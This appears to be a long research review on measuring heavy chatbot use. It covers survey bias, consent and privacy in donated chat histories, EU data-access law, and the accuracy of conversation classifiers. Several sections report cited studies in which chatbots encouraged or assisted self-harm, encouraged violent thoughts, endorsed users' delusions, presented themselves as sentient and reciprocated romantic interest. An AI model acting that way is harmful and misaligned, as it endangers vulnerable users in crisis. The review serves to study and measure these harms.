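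Even with the right target, weighting works only if respondents resemble nonrespondents of the same age, education and so on. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) compared surveys based on random samples with surveys of volunteers. After demographic weighting, 36% of the differences were still statistically significant in comparisons with one random sample, and 50% in comparisons with another.

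A Finnish gambling survey shows how weighted results can still undercount people with problems. Kontto, Tolonen and Salonen (2025), in *Using administrative register data for adjusting non-response bias*, studied a random sample of 19,741 adults, 36% of whom had responded. Of the respondents, 1.9% had a gambling problem, and ordinary weighting raised the estimate to 2.2%. Finland's official registers also cover people who ignore surveys, so the researchers could use everyone's income, employment and family situation to estimate the missing answers. This raised the estimate to 2.8%, which may still be too low if people with gambling problems avoid such surveys whatever their income or family situation. The estimated share of people who had gambled at all stayed between 82% and 83%. A chatbot survey could likewise get the amount of use about right and still miss many of the people in trouble.

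Providers can weight survey responses using better information than age and sex. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) corrected a reader survey by comparing respondents with a control group from Wikipedia's request logs, using features such as country, time and browsing sessions. *Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey* (2020) describes a survey in which Facebook modelled non-response from its internal data without receiving the individual answers, which university researchers kept. A chatbot company could do the same with minutes of use. This would correct for the overrepresentation of heavy users in a pop-up survey, but not for differences between heavy users who answer and those who don't.

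### Asking heavy users to recruit each other

Respondent-driven sampling can reach people who appear on no list, and public health researchers have used it with people who inject drugs. A few initial participants each receive a small number of coupons to pass on to others like themselves, and those recruits receive coupons to pass on in turn. Someone with many contacts is more likely to get a coupon, which is another form of size bias, so researchers ask participants how many eligible people they know and weight each participant by one over that number.

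Respondent-driven sampling assumes that members of the group know one another, that their contacts form one network, and that people pass on coupons more or less at random. This might work within a companion forum or among programmers who use the same coding assistant. It looks much less promising for people who talk to a chatbot alone at night and have told nobody. They may know no other heavy users, in which case no referral chain will reach them and weighting can't correct for their absence. The method could extend a forum sample to friends who don't post, but it can't support a claim about heavy users in general.

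### Checking who responded

If researchers have usage records for people who declined as well as for people who took part, they can compare the two groups. After 767 people had donated their ChatGPT histories, Sehgal and colleagues asked them for their Prolific records too. The 425 who agreed had a median of 0.252 conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for the 342 who didn't, and both groups sent a median of 1.18 messages a day. How much people used ChatGPT apparently had little to do with whether they agreed.

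That is reassuring only about the second request, because the 767 were what remained of 2,884 eligible people, and there are no logs for the other 2,117. Medians are also a poor way to detect changes at the extremes. The top 1% of 767 people is about eight people, and if half of them had dropped out, the medians would hardly have changed. Researchers interested in the heaviest users should compare response rates within the top 10% and the top 1%, which requires a very large or stratified sample.

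Sturgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether mentioning gambling had brought their estimate closer to the truth or further from it, and they suggested inviting people whose gambling was already on record. A chatbot company could do something similar, because it has records for everyone it invites. It could invite a stratified sample of accounts, randomly vary the wording of the invitation and see which heavy users respond to each version. This would show much about how response rates vary with amount of use, but not whether the heavy users who didn't respond were busy, happy or in trouble.

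## Consent and donated chat histories

Whether researchers may read the heaviest users' conversations depends largely on what each person agreed to, even if the researchers can identify those users perfectly. Heavy users have the most at stake because their histories contain the most about them.

### Terms, settings and studies

Everyone who opens an account accepts the provider's terms and privacy policy, which normally let the company store conversations, check them for abuse and analyze them to improve the product. Few people read the terms. Users probably expect automated checks and usage statistics, but not a researcher reading a year of messages about their marriage.

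*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that uses Claude to find patterns across conversations, so that human reviewers don't have to read the raw text. The researchers applied it to a million conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans. This limits who sees a conversation, but the users still haven't agreed to take part in a particular study.

The opt-out setting on the major chatbots mainly controls whether the company may train future models on a person's conversations. Someone who turns training off could reasonably believe they have opted out of all research, but the company may still store and analyze what they type. Leaving training on is weak evidence of consent, since many people never see the setting.

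Informed consent applies to one study. Before sharing any data, participants learn who is running the study, what the researchers will collect, who will see it, what could go wrong and how to withdraw. Of these agreements, only informed consent would lead someone to expect a stranger to read their messages.

Privacy policies also change while a user's chat history accumulates. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) collected 74 versions of 11 companies' privacy policies and counted 3,463 sentence-level edits between consecutive versions. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years has probably done so under several versions of its policy and may not remember any of them.

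### Interviews linked to usage

Anthropic Interviewer is a survey tool that runs on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans. For sessions completed since March 23, 2026, Anthropic may combine a person's interview answers with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries" of their Claude usage. It may also compare a person's answers across interviews to see how their views change. Staff who need the answers can see them, and the company may share them with outside researchers or journalists, depending on the choices people make during the session.

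Linking answers to usage could correct for people's poor memory of their own use. It could also show whether people who use Claude heavily for emotional support feel better or worse than those who use it heavily for code. But Anthropic's notice doesn't specify whether the summaries include the amount of use or how much detail they contain about each person, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the tool could identify the top 1% of users.

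People who accept an interview expect the company to analyze their answers, but they may not expect it to connect those answers to months of earlier conversations. The notice mentions choices about publishing and sharing, but no separate choice about connecting the interview to past conversations. A yes-or-no question at the start of the interview would provide one.

### From export to withdrawal

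In data donation, a person obtains their own records from a provider and gives them to researchers. ChatGPT users can request an export with a built-in tool, which produces an archive of all their conversations, along with account information and details of the models used.

The archive contains more than the donor sees on screen. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, explain that ChatGPT exports each conversation as a branching tree. If someone edits and resends a message, or asks for a new answer, the file keeps both versions. It also includes system messages that the app hides. A donor who scrolls through their chats before agreeing has therefore not checked everything they are donating.

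The next step is to filter the data on the donor's own device. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used a script in each participant's browser to remove names, email addresses and other direct identifiers before upload. A filter could remove much more and keep only the times and lengths of messages, which may be enough for a study of how many hours people spend with a chatbot.

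Researchers usually search for remaining identifying details after the upload. Moore and colleagues used a Microsoft program called Presidio to find names, email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced them with fake ones so that the text stayed readable. Such programs are good at detecting standard formats but much worse at catching a sentence that identifies someone indirectly, such as "I'm the only vet on the island".

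Donors should then be able to inspect the filtered file and delete what they don't want to share. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe no such step. Deletion creates a problem for research, since people will probably remove the most sensitive conversations first. A donation tool could ask permission to keep the time and length of each deleted conversation, so that researchers could still measure use and see how much was missing.

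*LLMs as Oracles* gave people who donated their ChatGPT or Claude history an analysis of what they used the chatbot for and how that had changed. The analysis is a good incentive to donate, and it helps donors see what a researcher could learn about them. It may also change how they use the chatbot, so a study that follows people over time should take its first measurements before showing them the analysis.

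After the transfer, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella kept the files on restricted university storage. But to label the conversations, they sent text to models from outside companies, including OpenAI and Google, under terms that bar the companies from training on it. The task description told participants about the study's purpose, the removal of names, the promise never to publish raw conversations and their right to withdraw. The paper doesn't list outside AI companies among the topics the description covered. Some people who are happy for OpenAI to hold their chats might object to Google receiving them.

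Donors can't fully withdraw their data once others have downloaded it, because the research team can delete only its own copies. A consent form should give the date after which withdrawal can no longer remove everything. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella decided against publishing the conversations because life events can identify a person even without a name, but they released each conversation's topic, purpose, language and month, joined to the donor's age, gender and country. Only 50 women in Pakistan took part, so exact ages could single some of them out.

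### 1,252 histories from four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited active ChatGPT users through Clickworker, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. Between December 2025 and February 2026 they collected 202,590 conversations from 557 people in India, 246 in Brazil, 243 in Nigeria and 206 in Pakistan. Two-thirds of the donors were men, and many were students. The median donor gave 60 conversations and the mean was 162.

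Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in every country, while work and coursework each accounted for about a fifth overall. Health and wellness was the largest topic in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. These shares mostly reflect heavier users, because the 530 people with at least 30 conversations over at least a year were 42% of the sample but supplied 78% of the conversations.

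The clearest advantage of complete histories is that they show how individuals change. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared 449 people's first three active months with their last three, a median of 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of individuals. The arrival of new users with different habits can't explain this increase, though changes in ChatGPT might.

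The level of expressive use is less certain than the trend. By the end of the period, the classifier labelled about a fifth of conversations expressive. In a check of 194 conversations, it identified 78% of those that a human reader considered expressive, but the reader agreed with only 35% of its expressive labels. If its error rates were the same throughout, the true share would be about 9%. One author also read 400 of the conversations labelled expressive and found that nearly all included a request for advice, information or help with a task.

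The study is informative about ordinary use in countries that earlier donation research did not cover, but its top 1% is only about a dozen people.

### Nineteen people with delusions

Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions alongside their chatbot use. They recruited participants between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Journalists referred some participants. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, the support group behind the 185 reports of harm. Identifying details were removed from these logs before the researchers saw them.

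A few people supplied most of the material. The largest log contains 121,415 messages, 31% of the total, and covers 583 days, an average of about 208 messages a day counting both sides of the conversation. The two largest logs together account for 48% of the messages, and the five smallest for less than 1%. The paper gives no time span for eight people, partly because some sent PDFs, which have no message times.

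Moore and colleagues wrote 28 descriptions of things a user or chatbot might do, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check every message against them. The model flagged 15.5% of users' messages for signs of delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages for presenting the chatbot as sentient. These figures are probably too high overall. When 280 randomly chosen messages were each checked against one description, the model found a match in 49. Most human raters saw a match in only 25, including 19 that the model had also matched.

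The researchers checked the most serious labels by hand and confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 expressing violent thoughts. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. It encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, according to the introduction and the chart, though the text elsewhere gives 17%. The paper also gives two different counts of participants who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, 19 in one passage and 15 in another.

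After a message of romantic interest from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic replies might keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed might both talk longer and become romantic. Moore told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. The logs clearly support the claim that chatbots play a role, because they contain many replies that endorsed or elaborated a false belief. But they can't show what would have happened to the same person without a chatbot.

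Like the 185 reports, the logs can't show how common such spirals are or whether heavy use makes them more likely. The researchers excluded logs with no signs of delusions, so every participant showed some, and Moore and colleagues warn that many of the behaviours they labelled also occur in harmless conversations. The study is most useful for showing, message by message, how a conversation about physics or a screenplay can become dangerous, which almost no other kind of evidence can do.

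### When the history is very long

At five seconds a message, the person with 121,415 messages would need about 169 hours, or more than four working weeks, to check their file. The smallest log in the same study would take ten minutes. Being able to review data before sending it therefore protects light users but offers very little protection to the heaviest.

Software can help by listing the names, places and health conditions it finds and letting the donor exclude whole topics or months. A donor could also give a sample, such as one week from every three months. This would leave far less to check and still show change over time, though it could miss a short crisis.

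Long histories are also harder to make anonymous. A filter that catches 99% of identifying details would miss one in a history that contains 100, and 50 in a history that contains 5,000. Details that seem harmless alone, such as a job, a town, a divorce and an unusual illness, can identify someone when combined.

Quotations can identify people too. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paraphrased their examples and removed exact ages, drug names and places. Moore and colleagues quoted messages word for word and summarized each person's story. This detail makes the evidence far more convincing, but readers might recognize some of these people, who had already appeared in prominent news reports.

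Donated chat histories also contain information about people who never agreed to take part. A heavy user may have described their partner's affair, pasted in a friend's texts or uploaded a client's contract. Researchers can't ask all these people for permission without revealing what the donor wrote. They can remove names and delete pasted documents, but anyone who knows the donor can still recognize the partner. The most protective approach is to label the conversations on the donor's device and collect only the labels.

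### Payment and age

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid a fixed amount for each completed upload, at or above the local minimum wage for the expected time. This pays people for their effort rather than their private information, but someone with 5,000 conversations gives up far more privacy than someone with 15 for the same money. Paying per message would be worse, since it would pressure poorer participants to share everything and reward anyone who padded their history. A small extra payment for time spent reviewing the file seems safer, and people who later withdraw should keep what they earned.

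Researchers who study minors normally need a parent's permission as well as the young person's own agreement. For a teenager who tells a chatbot things they hide from their parents, asking for that permission could cause harm. Ethics committees can sometimes waive it, but many studies exclude anyone under 18 instead. Their data can still contain children's conversations, because an 18-year-old who donated a complete history in early 2026 could include messages they wrote at 15. Donation tools could exclude everything from before the donor's eighteenth birthday unless the study has approval to use it.

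### Consent during mania or crisis

Valid consent requires a person to understand the study, weigh the risks and make a choice. Mania and psychosis can impair each of these abilities, and may also make someone unusually eager to take part. Two of the 19 people in the delusion study felt a need to tell authorities about their supposed discoveries. Someone who believes they have overturned physics may be delighted that a university wants to read their conversations, but horrified by the idea six months later.

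In their ethics statement, Moore and colleagues mention committee approval, removal of identifying details and training for the researchers, but they don't say how they judged whether participants were able to consent. Many participants had come to see their experience as harmful, which suggests that they had recovered some perspective. Relatives supplied some of the logs. One of the 19 had died by suicide and could not have agreed, and a family's understandable wish to prevent other deaths isn't the same as that person's consent.

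A psychiatric diagnosis alone shouldn't exclude anyone from donating their chat history, since most people with mental illness can make this decision most of the time. Researchers can ask participants to explain the study in their own words, then wait a few weeks and ask again before opening the chats. If someone seems to be in immediate danger, what the researchers owe them is a separate question from whether they may use the data.

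Long studies face a milder version of the same problem. A person who agrees in January to share future conversations doesn't know that they will lose their job in May and talk to the chatbot about it every night. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) tested one way to renew consent. Its browser extension detected a conversation with a chatbot and a later, related email, then asked the person to share their browsing from the time between the two. Only eight people took part, for two weeks, so the study can't show whether anyone would tolerate such requests for a year. Heavy users would also get the most requests and might start agreeing without reading them. A monthly summary of what the study has collected, with a button to delete any of it, would probably work better for them.

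### When a court wants the logs

Consent forms often promise confidentiality, but a court can order people to hand over records. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million de-identified conversations.

Donating a chat history creates a second copy that lawyers could demand. The risk is greatest in studies of harm, because participants or their families may be suing the provider. Moore and colleagues note that seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 included allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide. In the United States, a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health lets researchers refuse most demands for identifiable, sensitive data, but it doesn't cover the provider's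 copy. The surest protection is to delete the raw text as soon as the study no longer needs it. Researchers should also tell participants about any risk that remains.

### Rights to a copy

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right of access to personal data a company holds about them. A separate portability right entitles them to a machine-readable copy of the data they provided. This right covers a person's prompts, but it's less clear whether it covers the chatbot's replies. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that the ChatGPT histories in *Bowling with ChatGPT* came from people who used GDPR rights to obtain them.

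Companies don't always honor people's right to access their data. The privacy group noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) found that only 16.5% of the access requests noyb had sent to companies over eight years got a satisfactory reply, and almost 30% got no reply. Noyb brings cases against companies it suspects of breaking the law, so its results may be worse than average. An export button avoids the wait for a reply, but the company decides what goes into the file.

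The right of access may also become narrower. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, would let companies refuse or charge for some requests if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Verfassungsblog (2025) lists researchers among those who rely on the right. Uber drivers have also used it, and in 2023 a Dutch court upheld their requests for data about how the platform managed them (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

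Someone who requests their chat history to donate it has a purpose beyond data protection, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) reads the EU's proposed Digital Omnibus as allowing companies to refuse requests on that ground. Mondaq says more cautiously that a company would still have to show that a request was abusive or excessive, though the proposal would make this easier, and that the practical effect is uncertain. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments agreed their position in October 2026 and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Wyber (2026) writes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the package would also add the first definition of "scientific research" to the GDPR, which could affect whether a chatbot company's in-house studies qualify.

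### Whether EU researcher access reaches chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get data without finding donors. It requires very large platforms and search engines to give data to approved researchers who study systemic risks, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This is a first for an AI chatbot, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

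The designation may not cover the conversations most relevant to studying heavy users. It concerns ChatGPT as a search engine, with 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, but much heavy use involves no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they consider the question open. A second provision gives a wider group of researchers access to publicly accessible data, but this is little help for studying private chats.

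A sensible first request would be for usage metadata: how many people in the EU spend more than a given number of hours a month with ChatGPT, how that number is changing, and how many of them are active at three in the morning. OpenAI could provide this without releasing any conversations. A request for the conversations themselves would face much stronger privacy objections, because the users would not have agreed to share them. The law also applies this tier of obligations only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Smaller companion apps probably fall below that threshold, so researchers who want to study their heaviest users will still have to ask those users directly.

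## Classifying heavy users' conversations automatically

A provider with complete chat logs has far more text than its staff could read, and good reason not to let them read it. Providers therefore usually use a classifier, a program that labels each conversation or message. The classifier is now nearly always a language model given a written question, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support.

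In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the first large study built around a chatbot's heavy users. OpenAI used classifiers to look for affective cues, or signs of emotional engagement such as affectionate language. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before.

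### Who OpenAI's power users were

Phang and colleagues studied Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. From late 2024, they ranked users each day by how many messages each sent in this mode. Anyone in the day's top 1,000 joined the "power user" cohort and stayed in it for the rest of the study, however little they used ChatGPT afterwards. The control group was a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users.

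This rule selects people who had at least one day of unusually heavy voice use. Some of them probably talked to ChatGPT for hours every day, while others may have done so only once, for example to practice Spanish on a long drive. Only about half of the cohort used ChatGPT on 14 or more days during the study, partly because some people joined late. The rule also misses people who type to ChatGPT for ten hours a day but never speak to it.

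Phang and colleagues chose this cohort because they assumed that heavy use and emotional use go together. They could partly test that assumption with the control group, but most of the analysis covered only power users. Someone who talks to ChatGPT twice a week, always about their loneliness, would barely appear in it.

### Twenty-five questions about a conversation

EmoClassifiersV1 is a set of 25 classifiers with two levels. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 look for specific cues. Twelve of them cover the user's messages, six cover the chatbot's messages (such as calling the user "honey"), and two cover exchanges between them (such as agreeing to be boyfriend and girlfriend).

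A specific classifier runs only if a related broad one has returned yes. Otherwise the program records a no. This saves a lot of computing, but if the broad classifiers wrongly return no, the specific ones that depend on them never run. For example, if ChatGPT calls someone "sweetie" in a cheerful conversation that triggers none of the relevant broad classifiers, the program doesn't count the pet name.

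The results also depend on the exact wording of the questions. The question about affectionate language also covers "appreciative" language and gives "Thank you for being here" as an example, so it may pick up ordinary politeness. The question about distress when the chatbot is unavailable includes frustration at its "otherwise failing to serve the user's purpose", which covers ordinary annoyance at a voice assistant that keeps mishearing. Outsiders can spot such problems because OpenAI released the prompts.

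OpenAI's documents give different totals for the material analyzed. In the version that Phang and colleagues released in March 2025, the abstract gives over 4 million conversations and the introduction over 3 million. A later version gives over 3 million in both places, so that is the figure to use. OpenAI's announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), mentions nearly 40 million "interactions", which almost certainly refers to the roughly 36 million classifications, or about 12 per conversation. A preliminary comparison of voice and text used a separate set of 398,707 conversations.

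### A small group among the heavy users

Power users triggered every classifier more often than control users did, and they triggered some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues then narrowed the analysis to the roughly 6,000 power users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each classifier, they calculated the share of each person's conversations that triggered it and ranked people from the lowest share to the highest.

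Most classifiers flagged few or none of most people's conversations, often less than 1%. They flagged conversations regularly only in the last decile of users, and for a few people they flagged more than half.

The last decile consists of the 600 or so people with the highest rate of flags, who aren't necessarily the 600 who used ChatGPT most, and the group is different for each classifier. Heavy users differed greatly from one another, and most people who talked to ChatGPT far more than average showed few signs of emotional attachment. Chance may account for some of the steep rise at the top. The cohort was selected by message count, so it could include people with only a few very long conversations, and one flagged conversation out of two gives a rate of 50%.

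OpenAI also showed both groups an 11-question pop-up survey and received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. The two groups' answers were broadly similar. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey appeared only on the website, so it missed people who used ChatGPT only on a phone, where Advanced Voice Mode was at first exclusively available.

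For about 400 people, the researchers could compare survey answers with classifier results. The table shows the average share of conversations flagged, by response to "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend":

| Cue | Strongly disagree | Neither | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: affectionate language | 15.0% | 20.3% | 26.6% |
| User: seeking support | 10.8% | 16.6% | 21.4% |
| User: wanting the chatbot to have feelings | 3.3% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
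| Chatbot: personal questions | 26.6% | 37.2% | 45.3% |
| Chatbot: pet names | 0.8% | 2.7% | 11.2% |

This is decent evidence that the classifiers detect something real, because the survey answers came from the users themselves. But the relationship is loose, since people who firmly rejected the idea of ChatGPT as a friend still had 15% of their conversations flagged for affectionate language. The groups were also small, with four hundred people split among five answers, so a few individuals could account for much of the pet-name figure.

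### From flagged conversations to flagged people

A classifier labels conversations, but a study of heavy users needs a measure for each person. The simplest is whether the classifier ever flagged them, and for heavy users it's usually the worst. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a fraction f of conversations that contain no cue, and that its errors are independent. Someone who has N such conversations gets at least one false flag with probability

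1 − (1 − f)^N.

With f at 0.5%, which would be very good for a subtle emotional cue, three ways of scoring a person give quite different results:

| Conversations, none with the cue | Chance of ever being flagged | Expected proportion flagged | Expected number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| 500 | 92% | 0.5% | 2.5 |

If nobody in the invented population of 1,000 people from the first section had shown the cue, this classifier would still flag about 27 of them, nine from each of the three groups. A researcher would wrongly conclude that 92% of the heaviest users and 1% of the lightest had shown it.

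Phang and colleagues used the proportion of conversations flagged, which doesn't rise just because someone has more conversations. This measure is imprecise for light users, since someone with two conversations can score only 0%, 50% or 100%. It can also hide the number of flagged conversations. Someone with one desperate conversation out of 20 and someone with 25 out of 500 both score 5%, but the second person may need help far more urgently.

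A count of flagged conversations preserves that difference, but it also accumulates false flags. If researchers know the false-positive rate, they can subtract the expected number of false flags. They can also require more than one flag before labeling a user. Requiring five would reduce the 500-conversation user's risk of a false label from 92% to about 11%, but a user with only two conversations could never be labeled. A study of heavy users should probably report both the proportion and the count.

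In practice, a classifier's errors are rarely independent. A classifier that mistakes a novelist's dialogue for despair will probably do so in every chapter. Fewer people then receive false flags than if errors were independent, but those who do receive many, so requiring five flags does not protect them from being misclassified.

The same problem arises inside a long conversation if one flagged message is enough to flag the whole. Phang and colleagues labelled each platform conversation in a single query, but in a linked 28-day trial they labelled every message, and there they tested a correction. If a conversation has n messages, of which m are flagged, its adjusted score is the chance that a random draw of K messages includes at least one flagged message:

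1 − C(n − m, K) / C(n, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With K = 10, a 100-message conversation with one flag scores 0.1 instead of 1. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest participants relative to the rest, as expected, but left the overall pattern intact.

### Checking the labels against human readers

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples, but the paper gives no error rates. The two essential rates are precision, the share of flagged items that have the feature, and recall, the share of items with the feature that the classifier finds.

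Checking every flag by hand gives a classifier's precision. In the study of 19 people with delusions, Moore and colleagues did this for the two most serious labels. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%), but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). The same model was much less reliable for violent thoughts, even though both labels used a stricter cutoff than most in the study.

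This check can't show what the classifier missed. To estimate recall, people have to read messages that the classifier did not flag, which takes a lot of work when the events are rare. If one message in 2,000 mentions suicide, a random sample of 10,000 messages will contain about five that do.

An average over many labels can hide labels that the model applies poorly. Across 28 labels, Moore and colleagues found a kappa of 0.57 between the model and the majority of human raters, close to the 0.61 among the humans. But on the label for whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, the model's kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance. Agreement among the human raters was only 0.45 on that label, so its definition may be part of the problem.

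In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on companion chats, where emotional cues are much more common. They analyzed 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Three to five people labelled each transcript for 14 behaviors that might indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified. The researchers then tried three openly available models on the same task, and at least one setup met their standard for 12 of the 14 behaviors.

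Those results come from test sets with one positive example for every four negatives, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that precision would be different in real conversations. At that ratio, a detector with 90% precision and 90% recall wrongly flags 2.5% of the negatives. The users deferred to the AI on emotional matters in only 87 of their 12,726 messages, or 0.7%. At that frequency, the same detector's precision would drop to about 20%. Precision might be higher in practice, because half of the negatives in the test were deliberately difficult, but most flags could still be wrong.

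The two behaviors that no model detected were saying one no longer needs to talk to other people, and returning compulsively to the chatbot. These are arguably the closest of the 14 to problematic use. The first occurred five times and the second once, so the test gives little evidence of whether a model could learn to find them. More generally, the signs researchers most want to detect may be too rare to validate a model's detection of them.

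Researchers need to validate classifiers on a separate sample of heavy users' conversations. These conversations contain many private jokes and references to things said months ago, which a model given only a few surrounding messages may misinterpret. A classifier could perform well on typical users and badly on the top 1%, with little effect on its overall accuracy.

### Fiction, tone and language

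Role-play is a particular problem with heavy users, since a few prolific users account for most of the fiction in public chat data. OpenAI's prompts include an instruction to disregard stories that the user wants help writing, but none about role-play, in which the user speaks as a character and may be addressing "I can't live without you" to another character.

Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of 155 transcripts by hand because they were entirely role-play. Even so, one user's request to hear about the AI's "life as a spy" counted as treating it as a genuine companion, though the request might equally have been part of a game.

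Removing all fiction could also remove the conversations in which a delusion begins. One person studied by Moore and colleagues started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. It seems better to label role-play separately and report results with and without it.

Phang and colleagues analyzed only English conversations, and Moore and colleagues excluded non-English logs. A bilingual person who asks about work in English and talks about their marriage in Portuguese could pass OpenAI's 80% threshold and still have every emotional conversation left out. The voice study also relied on text transcripts, in which a joking "I hate you" looks the same as a sincere one.

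### Cues that come from the chatbot

Eight of OpenAI's 20 specific classifiers respond wholly or partly to what the chatbot does. If the company gives its model a warmer personality, these classifiers may flag more conversations even if users behave as before. In the linked trial, the chatbot produced more affective cues with the more engaging voice than with the neutral one, but participants' messages showed no consistent increase. Comparisons across months or products should therefore separate user cues from chatbot cues.

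Classifying the user's and the chatbot's messages separately doesn't show who is influencing whom. Moore and colleagues used parallel labels for both and found that chatbots were much more likely than usual to express romantic interest soon after a user had done so. The chatbot may be following the user's lead, but its reply could also encourage the user to go further.

Differences between voice and text conversations can also reflect who chooses each mode. In OpenAI's preliminary comparison, most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, voice users didn't clearly show more cues. Phang and colleagues suggest that people looking for emotional engagement choose voice.

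### Cues are not harms

Detecting affective cues in a conversation is different from detecting harm to the user. Telling a chatbot about a bereavement triggers several of OpenAI's classifiers, but it may do the person good. Someone who stays up every night with a coding assistant may lose their job afterward without ever having typed anything emotional.

Nguyen and colleagues labelled overreliance behaviors separately from relational harm, meaning a bad outcome linked to the AI or the relationship with it. They found at least one overreliance behavior in 63% of transcripts, but relational harm in only 10.5% (12 transcripts). The harms ranged from anger at a chatbot's clumsy reply to one divorce. The 10.5% figure may be too low because most serious harm would leave no trace in a chat, though it also includes some fairly mild upsets.

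The behavior labels and the harm labels overlap, which weakens the evidence that one predicts the other. The behavior "emotional dependence" and the harm "dependency" coincided 11 times, partly because they are defined similarly.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort someone's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

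Evidence that a distortion had actually taken hold, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. This separate measure also includes moderate cases, so it doesn't mean that most severe cases led to harm. Sharma and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to mention it. User satisfaction isn't a sign of safety either, because in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average.

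More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every "mild" conversation "moderate" would pass, but it would greatly inflate any count of moderate or severe cases.

### Conversations or people?

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations rather than users, because privacy restrictions limited them to one transcript at a time. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At that rate, the invented population's 8,600 monthly conversations would include about 29 such cases. These could come from 29 different people, nearly 3% of the population, or all from one of the ten heaviest users, and the appropriate response would be very different in each case.

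More recent work at Anthropic also samples conversations rather than users, so heavy users are overrepresented. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each analyzed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic, the teams could revise their setups after a trial run on the public WildChat collection, before the full run on Claude data. This is a useful safeguard because researchers can read WildChat's conversations and see where a classifier goes wrong.

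OpenAI has published estimates for people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these shares:

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figures aren't quite comparable, because the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Of the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that Sharma and colleagues cite, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

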